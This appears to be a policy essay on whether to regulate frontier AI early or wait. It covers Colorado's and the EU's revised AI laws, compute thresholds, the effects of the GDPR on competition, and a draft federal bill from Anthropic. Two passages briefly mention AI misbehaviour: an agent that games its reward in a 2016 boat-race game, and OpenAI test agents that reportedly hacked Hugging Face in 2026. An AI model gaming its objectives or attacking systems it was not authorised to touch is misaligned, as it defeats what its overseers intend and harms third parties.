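- It concentrates on decisions that go against the person concerned, and excludes nine kinds of activity, including scheduling, fraud prevention and marketing.
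- It requires businesses to explain an adverse decision and to tell people about their right to seek a human review.

The five core components that PYMNTS lists do not include annual impact assessments or the duty of reasonable care. Colorado seems to have replaced a law about how companies manage their systems with one about what they tell the people affected. An opponent of early regulation could say that the state still regulates AI decisions, and that the 2024 law made such regulation the starting point for every later negotiation. A supporter could say that legislators learned from criticism and wrote a better law, as they should. Both descriptions fit the facts, and which one seems right depends largely on whether the reader thought Colorado needed a law at all.

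### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Most were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported that the package would postpone the high-risk rules by at most 16 months. In June 2026 the Parliament gave the AI part its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council had also approved it by the end of that month.

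The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the August 2026 duties to December 2027 and the August 2027 duties to August 2028. The EU took about seven months to amend one of its best-known laws and finished about five weeks before the August 2026 duties would have applied.

The EU's reasons had little to do with new knowledge about risk. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies for technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, recounts that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, argues that the member states' delays mattered even more. The standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance without them, but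 the Act cannot work without national authorities to enforce it, and many governments had not finished setting these up.

Critics disagree about whether the EU changed too little or too much. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that it changed too little. She says the Act's main problems are in its design, but the omnibus changed only its dates and so "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain." She objects that the same standards are meant to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, although a standard that suits one may mean little to another, and that few organisations are qualified to assess products that fall under several EU laws at once. She adds that a company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it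 when the new deadline arrives.

Raposo is mostly right about the high-risk duties. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the original proposal left both the Act's risk categories and its substantive obligations alone, and the Parliament announced that the final text maintains the law's main provisions. But Raposo also names some real changes. The EU added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and companies had to comply by December 2026. It also created an EU-wide sandbox, a scheme where companies can test systems under supervision, and gave smaller companies priority access. According to the Parliament, the new text also removes overlapping rules on machinery safety. So legislators could change the substance of the Act when they agreed on a specific problem. Revising the high-risk duties would have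 required them to agree on replacements, which is much harder than agreeing on a later date.

Others think the changes came too easily. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry finds the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups say it goes too far. Muna Turki, writing for the German news site netzpolitik.org in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), notes that the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus without a full impact assessment. Turki was writing about a different part of the package, on data protection, but the complaint applies more generally. If legislators can weaken a rule without studying the consequences, a high r does not mean they will use it well. The Good Lobby (2026), a group that campaigns on lobbying and transparency, suggested that the omnibus may even have made the Act more complicated.

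### What these changes say about r

In the model, a government corrects its rule after learning how dangerous AI is. None of these three reversals happened that way. Trump replaced Biden, Colorado faced a lawsuit and strong industry opposition, and the EU was not ready to enforce its own law. The reversals show that governments can change AI rules quickly, which weakens the strongest version of the lock-in argument, but they are weaker evidence that governments will do so at the right time and in the right direction.

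Most of the changes also loosened or postponed a rule. The evidence that governments can strengthen a weak rule is mixed. Congress has failed for a decade to strengthen the protection of old emails. The EU added its ban on intimate images in seven months, but few companies wanted to defend the apps it targeted. A rule that restrained the largest AI developers would face much better organised opponents.

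Suppose a government has a 90% chance of loosening a rule it no longer needs, but only a 50% chance of strengthening one that proves too weak. With the other starting values unchanged, the two-period model gives a loss of 42 for acting early and 44 for waiting. Acting early is slightly better, whereas it was clearly worse when both probabilities were 50%, but the margin is too small to rely on. If a strengthened rule is as likely to fail as a first rule passed after waiting, the loss from acting early rises to about 49 and waiting is better again.

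### Whether repeal is easy only before a rule takes effect

Neither Colorado's law nor the EU's high-risk duties had started to apply, which fits the prediction that a rule is easiest to change before companies have paid to comply with it. A broader comparison gives the prediction some support but is not a clean test of it.

| Rule | Who had to agree to a change | Were its duties already in effect? | What happened |
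|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | The president | Yes | Trump revoked it in a day |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | Both chambers and the governor | No | A new law replaced it after two years |
| EU high-risk AI duties | Commission, Parliament and Council | No | Later dates, seven months after the proposal |
| EU data protection law | Commission, Parliament and Council | Yes, since 2018 | Member states agreed a negotiating position after eleven months |
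| US 180-day email rule | Both chambers and the president | Yes, since 1986 | The House voted for change twice, without success |

The two European rows are the most useful comparison, because the Commission proposed both changes on the same day and the same institutions had to approve them. The AI amendments were law by the summer of 2026. The amendments to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which companies have had to follow since 2018, moved much more slowly. The member states settled their own position on them only in October 2026, as Tomas Rudl reported on netzpolitik.org, and still had to negotiate with the Parliament. The difference may have other causes. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and changing the rules on it affects far more people than postponing rules that nobody has yet seen in operation.

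The AI amendments also had a deadline. If the EU had done nothing by 2 August 2026, the high-risk duties would have applied without the standards and authorities they needed. Colorado's legislators faced a similar date at the end of June. An approaching starting date makes legislators revisit a law despite a crowded agenda, much as a sunset clause does, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Once the starting date has passed, nothing forces legislators to look at the law again. This may explain the pattern at least as well as the compliance lobby does, since there is little sign in either case that companies had begun to defend the original rules.

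Biden's order does not fit the pattern, because some of its duties were already in effect when Trump revoked it. The number of people who have to agree seems to matter more than whether the duties have started. An executive order remains easy to revoke, while a statute may become harder to change after its first year or two.

For catastrophic risk, the important cases are therefore the laws that already apply, such as California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which the omnibus did not postpone. If legislators find parts of these laws useless and remove them within a few years, the lock-in argument will look much weaker. As of December 2026, legislators have had little time to do this.

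Even an easy repeal does not return the money companies have already spent, which is the sunk cost in Pindyck's pollution example. A company that began preparing for Colorado's law in May 2024 could have spent two years on a statute that never applied. Some of that work would still be useful, because the replacement law also requires companies to know which of their systems influence decisions and developers to document those systems. In Europe the duties are still due to take effect, so early preparation is less likely to be wasted. But companies that did nothing were better off in both places, because they kept their money while the deadline was postponed.

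After one AI law is delayed, companies may expect the next one to be delayed too, which would give them a reason to put off preparing. That would reduce the effort wasted on bad rules, but it would also weaken the protection that good rules provide. Legislators who want to be able to change a law later therefore have to accept that people will take their deadlines less seriously.

### The absence of rules also persists

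The obstacles to changing an old rule also make a first rule hard to pass. Several bodies have to agree, time is short, and businesses built under the existing arrangements will defend them. An AI company that has invested billions on the assumption that it may release models freely has at least as much reason to lobby against a first rule as a compliance software firm has to lobby against repeal.

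McGarity worried about ossification mainly because it stops agencies from protecting people. In his testimony he described the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which set standards for asbestos, benzene and several other dangerous substances in its early years. The agency slowed down as the rulemaking procedure grew more burdensome, and after 2001 its work on new standards for hazardous chemicals stopped. It did not propose a rule on silica dust until 2013, though it estimated that the rule would save nearly 700 lives a year. McGarity predicted that the rule would take years to complete, and the agency issued the final version in March 2016.

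Dickinson accepts that ossification can block new laws as well as preserve outdated ones, and he treats this as another reason to rely on courts and general legal principles. Relying on courts may be adequate when they can compensate people after the fact, but it does not help someone who, like Ball, wants to wait for better evidence and then regulate. A government that waits will need the same slow institutions to act quickly later.

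In the two-period model, gridlock therefore lowers q, the chance that a government which waited acts successfully, as well as r. If it lowers both to the same level, and whatever the government eventually passes works, the costs of waiting and acting early differ by at most 5, and when q and r are 0.5 both costs are 60. With these numbers, the slowness of legislatures gives hardly any reason to prefer one policy to the other. Advocates of waiting who cite lock-in have to show that changing an existing rule is harder than passing a new one.

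Advocates of waiting may be able to show that a law in force for many years is harder to change than the absence of a law. For laws that have not yet started to apply, the evidence from Colorado and Brussels suggests the reverse, because both legislatures had to decide by a set date. A country without an AI law has no such deadline, so Congress could let another year pass without voting on frontier models.

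## Rules written for the wrong risk

Even a law that is easy to amend may do little good while it is in force. In the two-period model, e is the fraction of the harm that an early rule prevents. With the other starting values unchanged, acting early is better than waiting only if e is above 0.76. Advocates of waiting expect e to be low because legislators who act early have to guess what the danger will look like. *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (National Law Review, 2025) raises the common worry that rules drafted for today's models could soon be obsolete or hold back newer and safer designs.

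### How a rule loses its purpose

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock explain how rules come to target the wrong risk. Legislators have a purpose that is hard to write directly into a rule, so they choose a measurable stand-in, or proxy. Then the technology changes and the proxy stops tracking the purpose. Winter and Bullock borrowed the idea from AI research. For example, in 2016 researchers at OpenAI wanted an AI agent to win a boat race in a video game, and rewarded it for scoring points. The agent drove in circles collecting bonuses, crashing into other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

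A proxy can cover too much or too little. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour does both, since some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it. But police can enforce it far more easily than an order to drive safely. An imperfect fit is therefore no reason to reject a rule, unless the fit is so poor that the rule no longer serves its purpose.

One of Winter and Bullock's examples is American export controls on supercomputers, which were meant to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Commercial computers soon passed that speed, and foreign companies were selling them too, so the Clinton administration raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then engineers could link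 ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a buyer who was barred from importing a fast machine could import many slower ones instead. The government kept this measure of speed until 2006. By Winter and Bullock's count, it had no significant relation to the purpose of the controls for nearly seven years.

This is a problem for the view that a rule is safe as long as officials can update it. Officials updated the number repeatedly, but no number could help once the speed of a single machine had stopped mattering. Still, the controls worked at first, and a few years of protection may be worth having. Winter and Bullock also do not compare new technologies with other subjects of regulation, so their cases are better evidence of how rules go wrong than of how often they do.

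### The compute threshold

AI laws use a similar measure. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a decimal point. A compute threshold counts all the operations used to train a model, however fast the chips work. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, or ten million billion billion. Ten thousand chips that each complete 400 trillion operations a second would reach it in about a month. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

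Training computation became a proxy for danger because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, describes its practical advantages. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and only well-funded companies use enough to reach the threshold.

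The EU wanted its AI Act to single out models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Erben and colleagues think it probably chose a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute because that captured such models when negotiators were drafting the Act. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

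The other common figure, 10^26, comes from Biden's 2023 executive order. The order used it as a temporary definition until the Commerce Department wrote its own, and set a lower figure of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still placed 10^25 at the frontier and 10^26 above it. A threshold above the frontier exempts existing models and applies to the next generation, whose abilities are hard to predict. California used 10^26 in SB 1047 and kept it in SB 53, so the figure remains in state law even though Trump has revoked Biden's order.

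### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, and computation keeps getting cheaper. Winter and Bullock report that the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Over time, a fixed compute threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer remarkable, while increasingly capable models fall below it.

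Distillation adds to the problem by letting a developer train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model acquires much of the large one's ability without repeating the original training run, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes as decoupling a model's capabilities from that run. Erben and colleagues cite a related result for artificially generated training examples. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a standard test of mathematical reasoning. A model with 1.3 billion improved from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original computation. But small models still seem less flexible than large ones across subjects, so a good score on one test does not show that a small model is dangerous.

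In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This computation counts towards the threshold, but it can add much more ability per operation than the earlier training on text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the computation for its R1 model on reinforcement learning, and Erben and colleagues describe the gains in reasoning as disproportionately large. They say they would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

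Developers can also give a finished model more computation each time someone uses it, so that it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. This extra computation does not count towards the threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that requires 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that does more computation per question.

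If the EU threshold was meant to identify the most advanced models, it caught a weaker model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, and missed a stronger one, DeepSeek's R1. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and R1's later training brings the total to about 4 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. R1, released six months after the Llama model, was much better at mathematics.

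The EU can get around this problem because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its test results, its number of users or the tools it can operate. Heim and Koessler (2024) noted in an earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, that the threshold is only the most concrete of several ways a model can enter the category. But before the Commission can designate a model, officials have to notice it, and the threshold was supposed to bring such models to their attention.

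### Thresholds as a first filter

Ball told 80,000 Hours that compute thresholds "are going to age really poorly" and that "we'll kick ourselves for having used them." He tried to keep one out of SB 53 but came to support the bill anyway, partly because of OpenAI's o1-preview, which used reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The model appeared about a month after the last amendments to SB 1047 and persuaded him that superhuman coding or mathematics was near. Those same techniques also weakened the compute threshold in SB 53.

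Most defenders of compute thresholds accept the technical criticism and want to use them only to select models for closer scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rejects using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, and Erben and colleagues recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Even Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, would keep it as a trigger for further scrutiny.

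This is a good defence when crossing the threshold brings only extra paperwork, which Casper and colleagues consider nearly harmless, but not when training above the threshold is banned. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers might avoid the monitoring by spreading a training run over many small clusters, much as buyers of ordinary computers got round the export controls of the 1990s. R1 also gives reason to doubt that a small training budget guarantees a weak model.

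Thresholds can also change what developers build. When a developer merges two trained models, adding up the computation used to train them may put the merged model over the threshold, even though its abilities have grown much less than the total computation. Erben and colleagues warn that counting computation this way could discourage useful techniques. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent in European law on genetically modified crops. The law covered a particular technique for altering DNA, so seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be no safer.

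Updating the threshold would help, but whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because less computation now produces the same ability. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk and a regulator can examine only so many. A regulator that wants to see what is coming next should raise the threshold as the frontier advances, but one that wants to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon should lower it. Until legislators decide which they want, nobody can judge whether the threshold is working.

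The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If tens of models exceed the threshold, the unit will have perhaps one or two people for each.

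Regulators could measure ability more directly. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to combine a model's scores on varied tests into one overall measure and use that to find the most advanced models. The drawback is that a developer can run the tests only after the model exists, whereas it can estimate computation before training begins.

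### The EU AI Act's late chapter

Legislators added the compute threshold late to the AI Act, a law they had designed around what people would use AI systems for. In 2021, the Commission proposed to ban uses with "unacceptable" risk, place heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and require mainly transparency for "limited" risks. This approach suited AI that does one job. A company selling software to rank job applicants knows how its customers will use it and can test how well it performs that task.

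General-purpose models do not fit this scheme. The same model can write a children's story, draft a contract or help with a cyberattack, and its developer cannot know in advance which a user will ask for. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, legislators responded to the arrival of models such as ChatGPT during the negotiations by adding a parallel set of rules based on training compute. The final Act therefore regulates AI systems according to how people use them, and general-purpose models regardless of their eventual use.

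Supporters of waiting can fairly say that the EU was lucky its legislature is slow. If it had adopted the 2021 text immediately, its main AI law would have contained no duties written for the models that now cause the most concern about catastrophe. But legislators noticed the gap, and they already had a bill they could add a chapter to. Starting early did not stop them from learning, although it left them with a two-part law that they might not have designed from scratch. The 2026 amendment, which postponed the high-risk duties, kept that division.

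Some critics think the original approach was right. Frazier and Reddie compare a large pickup truck that experienced drivers take slowly through a city with a small Fiat that a teenager drives at 90 miles an hour. The Fiat is more dangerous, so they would regulate how people use AI and check whether a model's training data suits that use. Wang and colleagues also prefer rules about uses and consequences. They argue that all uses of a general-purpose model share only technical features, such as the model's size, and that these features reveal little about most harms.

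This is persuasive for hiring, lending and medical advice. It works less well for catastrophic risk, because someone who wants to start a pandemic will not register that as the intended use, and punishing the person afterwards comes too late. Wang and colleagues make room for this. They accept technical proxies as a last resort if three conditions hold:

- Rules about uses would be impractical.
- The risk is severe and plausible, and comes from the technology itself.
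- The benefits of the proxy outweigh its harms.

A rule on help with biological weapons probably meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what the rule requires, which is the issue in Ball's example of a model that keeps learning.

### A model that keeps learning

Ball imagines a future model that has to operate a construction machine it never encountered in training. A person would climb into the cab, recognise the brake and the steering wheel, and work out the rest by trial and error. Developers might give models this ability in either of the two ways Ball described, and the two ways would need different rules.

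One approach is to give the model an enormous context window, the amount of text and other data it can take into account at once. Ball suggested 50 million tokens. The model could then keep a record of everything it had tried with the machine and consult it at each step, while its parameters stayed the same. Deleting the record would return the model to the state its developer tested. Existing rules could cope with this, because a test before release would still examine the model that customers use. Testers would need to try the model with long records as well as short ones, and someone would have to protect the records from tampering.

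The other possibility is a model that changes its own parameters as it works. Two identical copies would differ after one spent a month on a building site and the other spent a month in a chemistry laboratory, so a test before release would reveal little about either. A suitable rule would probably require repeated tests during use, limits on what a copy may learn, and a way to restore an earlier version. It would also have to specify who is responsible for what a copy learned from a customer.

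A model that keeps learning after deployment would also undermine the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues quote the Act's explanatory text, which defines training compute by activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". Under that definition, a model could start below 10^25, learn for years in use, and never cross the threshold, however capable it became.

Ball grants that some measures would be good in both futures. The example is a strong objection to a statute that makes one test before release the main safeguard, but a much weaker objection to a duty to report serious accidents, which makes sense however the model learns.

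### Wrong target, wrong measure, wrong remedy

"The wrong risk" can mean several different mistakes, and they are not equally easy to repair.

| Error | What legislators get wrong | Example | What a repair requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Where the danger comes from | An American law of 1992 regulated digital tape recorders, but people began copying music on computers | A new scope, usually by statute |
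| Wrong measure | How to recognise the dangerous cases | Supercomputer speed limits; the 10^25 threshold | A new number or a different measure |
| Wrong remedy | What the people covered should do | One test before release for a model that keeps learning | Different duties |

The tape-recorder law was the Audio Home Recording Act, another of Winter and Bullock's cases. Congress expected digital tape to become the normal way to copy music, and excluded recordings on computer drives. A court later held that an early MP3 player fell outside the law, and acknowledged that this would largely destroy the law. Changing the royalty rates could not have solved the problem, because the law covered the wrong machines.

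The 2021 draft of the AI Act had the wrong target, at least for catastrophic risk, and the Parliament and the Council had to agree to fix it. The 10^25 threshold is mainly a wrong measure, and the Commission can change the number by itself. A wrong remedy may be the hardest error to notice, because companies run the tests, the regulator receives the documents it asked for, and everyone can believe the law is working even though the danger is as great as before.

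Critics of early regulation often use evidence that a rule has one flaw to argue that it has others. For example, compute thresholds become outdated, which is a good reason to choose a different trigger or review the number often. But this problem does not show that frontier developers are the wrong companies to regulate, or that safety testing is useless.

### Rules that assume less about the risk

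A government can also write rules that depend less on its guesses about the danger. If it requires developers to remove certain biology papers from their training data, it assumes that the danger is biological, that it comes from those papers, and that removing them helps. If it instead requires developers to report serious incidents and publish how they assess catastrophic risk, they can describe dangers legislators never thought of. SB 53 mostly takes this approach. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can assess this reliably without knowing how people will use the model.

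Casper and colleagues made a similar case for process rules, and the two-period model shows why the type of rule matters. Suppose a safeguard rule turns out to prevent nothing (e = 0). With the other starting values, acting early then costs 87.5, compared with 44 for waiting, because half the time the useless rule stays in place of a better one. Now suppose the government adopts a disclosure rule that costs 1 at the start, costs another 5 if AI is benign and the rule is stuck, and does not prevent the government from adding a safeguard later. If the reports prove useless, the total is about 47, slightly worse than waiting. If they lower λ from 0.2 to 0.15 and raise q from 0.7 to 0.8, the total is about 35.

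These numbers are made up, and the assumption about adding a safeguard later is questionable, because legislators who have passed a disclosure law may feel they have dealt with AI and move on. Disclosure rules also need a scope, and SB 53 still uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations, so a company with a dangerous model below that line may have nothing to report. Disclosure alone doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model, and it is valuable only if someone reads the reports and can act on them.

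Legislators have also identified some dangers early and correctly. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the Commission's account of it lists chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control over autonomous models as examples of systemic risk. Ball lists cyberattacks among the threats that governments should prepare for in advance. In July 2026, days before the EU gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI's test agents hacked Hugging Face. Ignorance is therefore a much better reason to delay some rules than others. Ball does not know whether AI companies will come to resemble utilities or Standard Oil, which is a good reason to be careful with rules about the industry's structure but has little to do with whether developers should secure their test environments.

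But lawmakers can identify a danger correctly and still write a rule that doesn't fit it. The AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. The Commission says that developers of systemic-risk models must deal with risks that arise during development, at least for models they intend to sell in the EU. A developer could still argue that the Act does not cover testing a model it never plans to release.

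## Whether early rules favour the largest companies

Even a law that targets the right danger could drive out smaller AI companies and hasten the concentration of wealth and power that Ball fears. In the two-period model, harm to competition belongs partly in k, the initial cost of a rule, and partly in K, the further cost if AI proves benign and nobody can remove the rule.

Rules can help large companies in two ways. Compliance may cost every company roughly the same amount, which is a heavier burden for small ones. Large companies may also influence what the rule says. Either can happen without the other, since a rule that no company lobbied for can still burden small companies badly, and lobbyists may draft a rule that costs small companies nothing but fails to restrain large ones.

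### Fixed compliance costs

Suppose a law makes every AI developer hire compliance staff and an outside auditor, at a total cost of $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $10 million, which may be more than the smaller developer's profit.

The large developer may profit from the law. If the small one closes, its customers have $10 million a year to spend elsewhere. If the large developer wins all of them and keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it gains $3 million and pays $2 million for compliance. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to support a rule that is expensive to comply with. But if two large developers split the customers evenly, each gains only $1.5 million, which is less than it pays for compliance.

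Legislators can avoid much of the disadvantage to small companies by exempting them. Some costs also grow with size, because a company with twenty models has to test all twenty. Economists therefore have to measure how much a real law hurts small firms.

### The EU's data protection law

The best measurements come from studies of the GDPR, which since May 2018 has applied to almost any organisation, large or small, that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. They reasoned that a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of building it. The GDPR raised the cost, for example through legal advice, and lowered the revenue by restricting targeted advertising.

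Janßen and colleagues found that over a third of apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47%. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the apps that were never launched included future hits as well as failures. The researchers estimated that users would eventually lose about 32% of the benefit they got from apps, though this estimate excludes any benefit from better privacy.

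The figure for departures is probably too high. Google was removing outdated and non-compliant apps from its store in the same period, and nearly 117,000 apps disappeared in one day in March 2018, about two months before the law took effect. Apple's App Store, whose developers had to follow the same law, had no comparable fall. Janßen and colleagues considered changes in Google's policies but concluded that these changes came too early or too late to explain the departures.

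Their survey of 650 German app developers avoids this problem. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the damage. It suggests the law put off some developers, but it does not show that the largest companies gained.

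In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these vendors for visitors from the EU fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall fall in vendor use and rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors.

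This suggests another way for regulation to favour large companies. Even if a small vendor can afford to comply, its customers may drop it because they trust a well-known company to keep them out of trouble. A hospital that buys AI software might well reason the same way.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. An early version of their paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that, relative to the United States, the number of deals in the EU fell by about 18% and the average amount invested per deal fell by about 40%. The comparison cannot separate the GDPR's effect from anything else that changed differently in the two regions during those months, and it covers only the short run. Investors may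 have postponed some deals until they understood the law.

### Why frontier AI is different

Apps are cheap to build, so even a modest compliance bill can stop a developer from building one. A training run above the EU's compute threshold costs tens of millions of euros. If compliance adds $2 million to a $50 million run, the total rises by 4%, which is unlikely to deter a company that could raise the $50 million. A few companies already dominate frontier AI because the models are expensive to train and run, and they would do so without any regulation. The GDPR studies cannot show how much an AI rule would add to that dominance.

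Frontier laws also leave out most small developers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it exempts start-ups and smaller companies, and the bill's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that line, $2 million is 0.4% of revenue. An exemption based only on a compute threshold will weaken over time, because computation keeps getting cheaper and more small companies will cross a fixed threshold.

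The GDPR is a better guide to laws about how people use AI, such as Colorado's or the EU's high-risk duties. A ten-person firm that sells software for ranking job applicants looks much more like an app developer than like OpenAI. This is a problem for Frazier and Reddie's proposal to regulate uses instead of models, because it would bring many more small companies under the law.

Size exemptions do less for people who depend on open-weight models. Developers who publish a model's parameters cannot shut down other people's copies or see what users do with them, so a law that requires developers to do this effectively bans publication. The developer may be a company as large as Meta, which no size exemption would cover, but many of those harmed would be researchers and small companies that run and modify the published model. They would have to buy access from one of a few large companies instead.

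Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, made a broader version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He warned that licensing and monitoring AI development would concentrate power, because people inside the licensed companies could use the full models while everyone else got restricted products. His objection is much stronger against a licence than against a reporting duty, because a regulator can refuse a licence or take years to grant it, which would protect companies that already have one.

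Howard identifies a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against the harm an open-weight model could do. Restricting a model to a few companies may be worth some loss of competition if the model would help a terrorist start a pandemic, but otherwise it gives those companies power without any benefit to safety.

### How companies shape rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because governments can keep out their competitors. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since it was created in 1938. Each existing airline had a lot to gain from this, while each passenger lost only a little on a ticket, so the airlines were much better organised than the passengers.

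Economists call this regulatory capture, when regulation is steered toward the interests of the industry it is supposed to restrain. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues at RAND and Harvard, defines capture more broadly than Stigler did. Its definition requires an outcome against the public interest and company influence that helped cause it. This includes weakening a good law but not supporting one.

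Regulation of new fields may be more prone to capture because officials know so little about them. Dickinson says that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask experts, who in AI mostly work for the dominant companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Universities offer only limited help, since many academics need the companies' computers for research.

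Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It predicts more pressure from groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. A rule that bars AI from giving medical advice might protect patients, doctors' incomes or both.

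### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill on frontier AI that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The company had campaigned for strict rules. In June it argued that state laws should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous (Quartz, 2026). It had also asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models.

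Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Independent evaluators would assess developers and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

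Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collected the objections of safety advocates:

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that nothing told it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
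- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, which lawyers call preemption, and would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

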